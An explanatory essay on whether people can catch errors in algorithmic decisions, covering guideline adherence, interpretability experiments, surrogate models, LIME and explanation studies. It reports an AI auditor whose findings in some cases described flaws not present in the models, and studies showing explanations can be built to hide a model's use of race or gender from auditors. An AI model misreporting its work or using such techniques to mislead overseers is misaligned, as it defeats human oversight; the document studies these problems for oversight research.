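Doctors can also do worse by departing from a simple rule, even when they know it and have the facts to apply it. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots, and so strokes. Anticoagulants reduce clotting and prevent many of these strokes, but they can cause serious bleeding. To weigh the two risks, American guidelines used a score called CHADS₂. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. From 2006, the guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points.

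In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), Jason Abaluck and colleagues examined whether doctors in the US veterans' health system followed this advice. A doctor might reasonably leave out the drug for a patient who would gain little from it. To check this, the researchers used data from randomised trials to estimate how much different kinds of patient benefit, and compared the estimates with doctors' prescriptions. The differences in benefit they could measure didn't justify the doctors' departures from the guideline. Stricter adherence would have prevented more strokes.

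Lack of awareness of the score only partly explained why doctors departed from the guideline. The researchers took a doctor's first mention of the score in a patient's notes as a sign that the doctor knew about it. Doctors followed the guideline more closely after that, but they still often departed from it. Making every doctor aware of the score would therefore have prevented far fewer strokes than getting them all to follow the guideline.

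Some of the departures may have been better than they looked. A doctor may know that a patient keeps falling over or won't come in for the regular blood tests that the older drugs require, which the trial data wouldn't necessarily reflect. But other research suggests that doctors made some of them for a worse reason, a bad experience with another patient. In 2006, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reported that doctors in Ontario prescribed the anticoagulant warfarin less often after one of their patients had bled badly while taking it. They didn't prescribe it more often after an untreated patient had a stroke. Doctors feel they caused a bleed, but they can't tell which patients would have had a stroke without the drug. The weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted in a similar way to a violent arrest unrelated to the defendants in front of them.

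### Which reasons hold up

The most defensible overrides in these studies rest on a specific fact that the rule leaves out and that should change its recommendation. The planner knows about next month's promotion, and the doctor knows that the patient can't feel his feet. Both can state their reason before they know the outcome, and a colleague could check it. The employee who blames a coach party for last week's sales also gives a specific reason, but she made it up to explain a recommendation she already disliked.

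Overrides that nearly all go the same way are also a bad sign. Planners' upward adjustments were too optimistic, and Zara's managers kept cutting prices. People with scattered pieces of private information would probably correct a reasonably unbiased model in both directions. A steady lean in one direction may mean that the model's cut-off is wrong, that the people have a different goal, or that they are biased. A company can partly correct bias with statistics, and Fildes, Goodwin and their co-authors built models to remove it from planners' adjustments.

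Whether people apply a rule themselves or review its recommendation may also matter. An emergency doctor who has learned the ankle rules collects the facts and reaches the answer during her own examination. Tapestry's employees, Zara's managers and the hiring managers all received a finished recommendation, often one that contradicted what they already thought. Simplicity helps the doctor remember the rule and apply it correctly, but it mostly gives people reviewing a recommendation grounds to dispute it.

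The difference isn't absolute, since the atrial fibrillation score is as easy to learn as the ankle rules and doctors still departed from it too often. But the difference limits what the ankle trials can show about oversight. They tested whether doctors who had learned a good rule made better decisions than doctors who hadn't, not whether doctors who understand a model can tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

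## What seeing inside a simple model does to error detection

The Tapestry experiment compared two different models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead gave people the same predictions and varied how much of the model they could see. They preregistered four experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data from 3,800 people in total. They separately measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how closely participants followed it and how well participants corrected its mistakes.

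### The same prices, shown in different ways

The participants were American online workers, and their task was to estimate what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Most of them also saw a model's estimate, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The simpler version of the model used only two of the eight facts:

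price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the shorter version gives $840,000 (350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000). The longer version kept these three terms and added more for the other six facts. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so neither gave people better predictions.

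In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts, with its coefficients (the dollar amounts in the formula) either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. People practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

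People who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact version with its coefficients hidden. They said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On average, people with a model priced these apartments better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its estimates.

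Showing all eight coefficients seemed to make things worse. People who saw them were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The formula may have been too long for most people to use, even though they could see all of it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

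### The apartment with three bathrooms

The formula has a weakness. Each bathroom adds $350,000, however few bedrooms the apartment has, so the model overprices a small apartment with several bathrooms. The researchers tested people on three apartments of this kind, shown here below an ordinary one:

| Apartment | Two-fact model's price | Real price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 788 sq ft | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
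| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | none (invented) |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | none (invented) |

In the first experiment, people who had seen the formula corrected its $1.5 million price for the 726-square-foot, three-bathroom apartment less than people who hadn't seen it, even though the formula gave them enough information to see why the price was too high. With one bathroom instead of three, the formula would price the apartment at $816,000. People with no model gave lower estimates than people with one.

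The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. People who saw the coefficients didn't differ significantly from the others in how far they departed from the model's price, but their estimates were further from the real price. People with a model also did worse on this unusual apartment than people without one, although the model had helped with ordinary apartments.

New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. The results were nearly the same. Again, people who saw the coefficients corrected the three-bathroom price less.

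### Why a visible formula might hide an error

In the third experiment, visible coefficients no longer made a detectable difference to how well people corrected the model's errors on the odd apartments. To measure how much weight people gave the model's advice, the researchers asked 1,000 people to price all twelve apartments before telling them about the model. People then saw the model's prices and could revise their own. They gave about the same weight to the visible two-fact formula as to the hidden eight-fact one. One group saw the same prices labeled "Human Expert" and treated them no differently, unlike Logg's participants, who preferred advice from an algorithm.

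A pilot for this experiment suggests that people have to make their own estimates before they learn how the model works. In the pilot, people gave a first estimate for each apartment after using the model on earlier ones. Those who could see the two-fact formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price, even though they hadn't yet seen that price. They had probably learned the dollar amounts in the formula and started using them. That is useful if a company wants to teach its staff a good rule, but their estimates are then no longer an independent check on the model.

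Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed information overload as one of two causes of the harm in the first two experiments. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and only one bedroom.

Their other proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed a high price, while those who didn't had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. That lower guess was a better starting point for their own estimate, even though it was wrong about the model.

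The fourth experiment tested these ideas with 800 people and the two-fact model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. For the two apartments with three bathrooms, half of the participants also saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account.

Without the message, people again corrected the prices less when they could see the coefficients, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. The message made people correct the prices more, and among those who saw it, showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

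This is consistent with information overload, but the researchers didn't measure what people noticed. The coefficients may also have led people to accept the price. Participants read in the instructions that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000", and someone who believed this might accept a high price for three bathrooms even after noticing the layout. The warning could have weakened that belief as well as drawn attention to the layout. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the data are also consistent with a smaller difference that remained despite the message.

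These experiments don't show that transparency generally makes people worse at catching errors. The participants were lay people, and the evidence comes from a few apartments of one unusual type, all of which the model overpriced. An estate agent might notice the extra bathrooms at once, whether or not the coefficients were shown. The practice apartments were all ordinary, so participants had little chance to learn how to use the formula to look for mistakes. But seeing the coefficients didn't help people correct the model in any of the four experiments.

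### Other tasks and other people

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested a more flexible transparent model, a generalized additive model. Like the apartment formula, it adds up a separate contribution from each fact, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. A person can read each curve on its own graph.

The researchers asked 280 people to forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. About half of them saw the model's graphs. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of people who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60% of people who didn't. Forecasts missed by 109 bikes on average with the graphs and 116 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that reliably detecting such a small effect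 on accuracy would have required about 1,300 people. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%, much as it had for Dietvorst's participants.

This is weak evidence about error detection, because the researchers didn't separately test people on cases where the model was badly wrong. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 could see its predictions, and the researchers take this as a sign that people can correct its shortcomings. But each person made only 20 forecasts, so some of the 68 may just have been lucky.

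Some models are only partly transparent. A concept-based model, for example, is a neural network that first estimates features people can name, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then uses those estimates to predict the species. People can't easily follow how the network gets from the photograph to the wing colour, but they can look at the bird and check whether the colour is right. With some of these models, they can also correct the colour and see whether the predicted species changes.

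Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tried such models on 104 people playing blackjack. The model read the cards from a picture, estimated concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Half of the players had a less accurate model, which the researchers had trained on a deck with differently designed aces and sevens. Players chose the best move more often when they could see the concepts:

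| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

This result is encouraging, but each of these groups had only about 13 people and the improvement was barely significant on a lenient test. The players could see the cards, so they could tell when the model had misread one. Similarly, Allegheny County's hotline workers could look up the records that their tool had got wrong.

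Other players could also edit the concepts, and they kept correcting misread cards throughout the session. But players who made edits didn't choose significantly better moves than players who made none. When players used the accurate model, their edits tended to make its recommendations worse.

Furby's team also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each, using a model that diagnosed seven of the ten correctly. They agreed with the model's first suggestion 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. If every answer was one of two diagnoses, these figures imply that they accepted roughly half of the model's wrong suggestions and rejected about a tenth of its right ones.

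The doctors were therefore selective enough to do better than the model alone. With a model that is right 70% of the time, their *h*/*a* ratio had to exceed 2.3, and it was about 5. But all of them saw the concepts, so we can't tell whether they would have done just as well with only the photographs.

### The case for transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for transparent models. She argues against using a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, when a transparent model would perform as well. Developers often keep the black box and add an explanation, usually a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the black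 box unnecessary. If the surrogate's predictions differ from the black box's in a tenth of cases, a person who reads the explanation doesn't know which cases those are.

The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Rudin says this is often untrue when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for:

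- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the best balance between accuracy and length. The designer chooses how much each additional rule must improve accuracy. At a setting of 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The result fits the older finding that crude formulas often predict about as well as refined ones. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage with images, but thinks developers can build some transparency into those models too.

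Short models also give clerks fewer entries to mistype. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin also argues that transparency helps people consider facts the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and know to weigh the seriousness separately.

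The apartment experiments count against this argument. People who saw the two-fact formula could see that it left out bedrooms, but they adjusted less for the odd layout than people who hadn't seen the formula. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than their scale, even though they knew which facts it used and had more training and more reason to be careful than online workers.

Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent models are at the same task. Either rule could be worthwhile even if transparency never helped anyone catch an error in an individual case, because transparency can help people find faults in a model before they use it.

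### How researchers found the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, which means there was an 86% chance that a network would give a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Logistic regression, a standard weighted formula, had an AUC of 0.77.

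The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The researchers took this rule to the project's doctors at their next meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk by Caruana.

The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. But without that care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

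Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed this fault. The patients with asthma in the test data had received intensive care too, so a model that predicted a low risk for them looked accurate. Correcting the fault could have lowered the model's test score.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without patients who had asthma, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the networks might have rated them as low-risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It also had the asthma problem, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

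Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients and fitted a generalized additive model that also included some pairs of facts. A doctor could view each of its 56 terms as a graph or a coloured map. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a common black-box method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

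The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the earlier project had missed. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, perhaps because they, like the asthma patients, received earlier or more aggressive care. If doctors confirm this, they can delete the term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model.

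Someone who deletes every surprising term could easily remove real patterns. For example, Caruana and colleagues found a small jump in risk at age 67 that might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance. They warn against assuming that the graphs show what causes deaths.

Whether a term is a mistake can also depend on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients with asthma will fare with the care they normally get, while a doctor is deciding whether they should get that care.

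### Auditing a model and reviewing a case

The pneumonia researchers were auditing a model before use to find the kinds of cases it would get wrong. The people pricing apartments were reviewing individual outputs and had to decide whether each one was wrong. An auditor can spend a day on one term, ask a doctor about it and correct it for every future patient. A reviewer may have only a minute, sees mostly correct outputs and has to notice the same fault again each time it matters.

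Suppose the uncorrected pneumonia model would wrongly send home 200 patients with asthma. An auditor who corrects the asthma term prevents all 200 errors. If doctors review each recommendation instead and catch 60% of the errors, 80 of these patients still go home. But an auditor can't correct the model for a rare condition that nobody recorded in the data, though the doctor who examines the patient might notice it.

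In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their formula's coefficients that it would overvalue additional bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments around that flaw. But seeing the same coefficients made participants less likely to correct it.

Auditors miss a lot even when a model is readable. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists models that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with a generalized additive model, and five with a black box and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the model's inputs.

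The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at exactly that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one.

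Kaur's team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's and found them less taxing, which supports Rudin's preference for transparent models. But for either type of graph, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the scores meant.

For about half of these people, the researchers had rearranged the labels on some graphs so that the least important facts appeared the most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to put it into use. People with more experience of machine learning read the graphs better and were more reluctant to use the model.

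Neither Kaur's study nor the pneumonia project compared auditors who could see inside a model with auditors who couldn't, so they don't show how much transparency adds. The pneumonia case is still strong evidence that transparency can expose a dangerous fault that accuracy tests miss. But the asthma rule was unusually easy to question because it contradicted what doctors already believed. An auditor is more likely to overlook a term that is wrong but plausible, such as a high price for a bathroom.

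Auditors' findings can also help the people who review cases. The red message in the fourth apartment experiment depended on the researchers already knowing which layouts the model would overprice. A hospital that knew about the asthma problem but couldn't repair its model could warn doctors whenever a patient had asthma. For undiscovered faults, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but they haven't tested whether its warnings would work as well as the red message.

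## Simple surrogate models of complex systems

The pneumonia researchers could repair their additive model because they could read it. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so auditors sometimes read a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Rudin points out that a surrogate must differ from the complex model somewhere. For oversight, it matters most that the surrogate imitates the complex model well in the cases where the complex model makes mistakes.

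### How to build a surrogate

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one across every kind of case. To build one, a researcher runs the complex model on many cases, records its outputs, and fits a linear formula or a small decision tree to them. A decision tree sorts cases with yes/no questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, and gives every case in the same final group the same answer. The fitting doesn't use the true outcomes, so a surrogate can copy the complex model's mistakes as easily as its correct answers.

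Decision trees quickly run out of cases. If each question halves the cases, six questions leave only about six of 400 patients in each group. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimated how characteristics varied among real patients, generated as many artificial patients as each branch needed, and ran the complex model on them. In all 12 comparisons, the resulting trees matched the complex model more closely than ordinary trees did.

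Chance still affected which questions appeared in the tree. The researchers built ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 artificial patients to choose each question. On average, two of these trees had the same question in 67% of positions, so two auditors could get noticeably different explanations of the same model.

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. When the outputs are numbers, researchers often instead report R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

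### LIME

A surrogate that is short enough to read may be too crude to imitate a complicated model everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed imitating the model only near the case that someone wants explained. For a classifier that sorts messages by topic, their method, LIME, works like this:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the message by deleting random words.
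2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from a handful of words.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the complex model and *x* is the case. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

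L = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum covers all the altered copies *z*, and the weight πₓ(*z*) shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original. The second term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words, so the penalty is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% chance of coming from a forum about atheism. The chance would fall to 50% without the word "Posting" but only to 89% without "God". LIME would give "Posting" a weight of about 0.4 and "God" almost none. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier that relied on "Posting", a word from the message headers that has nothing to do with atheism. The classifier still got 94% of its test messages right because they came from the same forums as its training messages and had similar headers.

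LIME's weights apply only to messages similar to the original. Even for those messages, a short linear formula may fit the model badly if the model's output depends on combinations of words. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

### What high fidelity can hide

Suppose a complex model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 wrong. A surrogate gives the same answer in 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. That figure doesn't reveal where the 50 mismatches are:

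| Where the mismatches fall | Model's errors that the surrogate reproduces | Surrogate's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on the model's errors | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Spread at random | about 47 of 50 | about 90% |
| All on the model's correct answers | 50 of 50 | 90% |

A surrogate that matches a model on 95% of cases can still miss all of the model's errors, if those errors are the 5% of cases where the two disagree. Its rules will look sensible and give the right answer every time, so an auditor who reads them will learn nothing about how the model fails. If the two instead disagree only on cases the model gets right, the surrogate is equally faithful and less accurate, but its rules reproduce the errors the auditor is looking for.

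A small surrogate only has room for patterns that affect many cases, so it tends to copy a mistake that follows a broad pattern and leave out one confined to a small group. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, for example, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then planted flaws in 24 copies. In eight of these, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for patients with a certain combination of characteristics, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%.

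An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms had an R² of at least 0.90 for every model and 0.96 on average. But it had terms for only two combinations of facts, so it could at best approximate a flaw that affected patients with some other combination.

A surrogate can also give the same output as the model for a different reason, even with perfect fidelity, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?*. In a simplified version of their argument, everybody in one postcode is Black and everybody in another is white. A model that decides by race and a surrogate that decides by postcode will then make the same decision in every case.

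*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of imitating random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found a milder form of this problem. The methods that best matched a forest's predictions didn't necessarily best match its use of variables.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate and proposes judging it by how well it answers chosen questions about the system. An overseer mainly needs to know where the model goes wrong, so fidelity on the model's errors alone would be a more useful measure. In the example, this fidelity is 0%, about 95% or 100%, depending on which cases the surrogate and the model disagree on. An auditor has to find some errors before she can calculate it, but a surrogate that reproduces those errors may then show what they have in common.

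### A surrogate that exposed an error

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An older formula raised the estimate by 15.9% if the patient was Black. Medical societies have since abandoned this adjustment because race is a social rather than a biological category.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still adjust estimates of kidney function for race. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients, asked three models for estimates, and fitted a formula like the medical one to the answers. Estimates for Black patients were higher than for otherwise identical white patients by 15.3% with GPT-4 and 22.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the difference with Gemini 1.5 Pro was under 1%. If GPT-4 estimated 55 for a white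 patient, it would estimate about 63 for a Black patient with the same results, which could make kidney disease look milder than it is.

Newer models have replaced all three, but the method shows that a surrogate can expose an error that might look plausible in any single estimate. The surrogate reproduced the error across thousands of patients and traced it to one term. The researchers also assigned race at random, so no other fact could stand in for it the way the postcode did.

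The researchers found the bias because they already suspected it and included race in the formula. A surrogate without that term would not have revealed the bias. Finding it does not show whether doctors who saw the formula would correct the estimates.

### What people conclude from a surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the photograph. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the parts of each photograph that most affected the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

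This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Also, nearly half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw the explanations.

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a surrogate can have the opposite effect. They built a bail model that used race and gender, which law students had said it shouldn't, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant. They then built three surrogates of it. Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use:

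| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. The students could not tell from the fidelity scores that they were being misled, because the scores were nearly the same for all three surrogates. The researchers misled them on purpose, but an honest developer could mislead people by accident if other facts predicted race well enough to replace it in the surrogate. Only one of six other students trusted the model when they could explore several explanations of it, but six people are too few to show that this approach solves the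 problem.

Explanations can also hide bias in other ways. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could base its decisions on race or gender while LIME and SHAP attributed them to harmless facts. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) showed a similar weakness in surrogate trees. Even if a model rejects every member of a group, the question about group membership may appear so far down the tree that a reader overlooks it.

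Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one group about the possible cues and left the other to find them.

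Among people who hadn't been told about the cues, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. One kind also lowered the rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3. Only one kind of explanation led people who knew about the cues to reject the faulty classifier.

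None of the three kinds was a surrogate like LIME, but the study suggests a limit to the husky result. People easily notice and suspect snow, but few would think to suspect a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues, more hopefully, that some may reveal unknown cues.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers often assume that people will understand a model better if its explanation is more correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI. The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap highlighted a stretch that overlapped with the right one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice lines with the answers shown, participants predicted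 the AI's answers for another 20:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would get 50% right. The difference between the two most correct heatmaps could be due to chance, but people with the two least correct ones learned almost nothing. Even so, 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps.

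Even among the 51 people who had a fully correct heatmap, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used.

These percentages measure overlap in a picture, not the share of matching outputs, so they don't translate into a minimum fidelity for surrogates. The simulated AI was also always right, so participants had no errors to catch.

People may also read things into an explanation that it doesn't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, the participants often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, one curve showed how a single applicant's score would change with one fact, and some participants took it as evidence of how important that fact was. Readers of a LIME explanation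 can easily make a similar mistake by taking the weights for one case as a description of the whole model.

Giving people more explanations didn't reliably correct these misreadings. In an online study of 316 people, a chatbot helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions by telling them what an explanation couldn't show and then supplying the missing information. The study tested whether participants understood the explanations, not whether they caught the model's errors.

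### The case for surrogates

Defenders of surrogates can point out that an auditor doesn't need a perfect copy of a model to find a pattern that runs through all of it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by showing LIME's explanations of the forum classifier to online workers with no training in machine learning, who marked words the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on websites outside their training data.

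Other workers chose between that classifier and a cleaned-up version. The original was right more often on forum messages (94% versus 89%) but less often on new websites (57% versus 69%). The workers were good at using the explanations to identify the cleaned-up version as the better one. The law students also rejected the bail model when its surrogate included race and gender. People can therefore use surrogates to judge or repair a model, at least when the fault is easy to recognise. None of these tests measured whether people could tell which of a model's individual outputs were wrong.

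A black box with explanations may also be more accurate than a transparent model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model fitted directly to the outcomes. The paper argues that explanations of the black box recover most of what the readable model would have shown, but acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

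AI systems can now do much of the auditing. Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra query their stroke models without seeing inside them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and ranked it as the top problem in 68 of those. It also wrote surrogates with an average R² of 0.976, higher than the analyst's. But these surrogates typically had 128 terms, and most people in the apartment experiments couldn't make good use of a model with eight terms.

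The AI's lists of problems need checking too. Of the reports a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The AI also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. The researchers had told the AI which three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written to find them caught all 24 planted flaws. The study didn't test what a doctor would do with such a list.

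Defenders of surrogates can also argue that a disagreement between a surrogate and its model is a useful warning. A surrogate that differed from the model on all of the model's errors and nowhere else would explain none of those errors, but it would flag every one without a false warning. Most surrogates are less accurate than the models they imitate, which makes their warnings less reliable. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, its surrogate answers 940 correctly, and they disagree on 50. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the model must be right in 30 of the 50 and the surrogate in 20.

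A reviewer who checked those 50 cases would see 20 of the model's 50 errors, far more than in 50 cases picked at random. But always siding with the surrogate would lower accuracy from 95% to 94%, so the reviewer needs some other way to tell the 20 errors from the 30 correct answers.

None of these studies tested such an alarm with people. The closest evidence is the red message in the apartment experiments, which made people correct the model more. But the researchers showed it only where they knew the model's price was too high, while most of the alarms in this example would be false.

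## Explanations of single predictions

A surrogate can help an auditor find a fault that affects thousands of cases, but most explanations are for someone deciding a single case. A doctor sees an AI's diagnosis with part of the X-ray highlighted, or a moderator sees a verdict on a message with the most influential words in colour. These explanations work as a safeguard only if they help people reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

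### Telling discernment from trust

Like extra trust in a rule, an explanation can raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting errors. In this invented example, an AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and two different explanations each raise the user's accuracy from 76% to 78%:

| | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
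| No explanation | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 74 | 16 | 78 |
| Revealing explanation | 68 | 10 | 78 |

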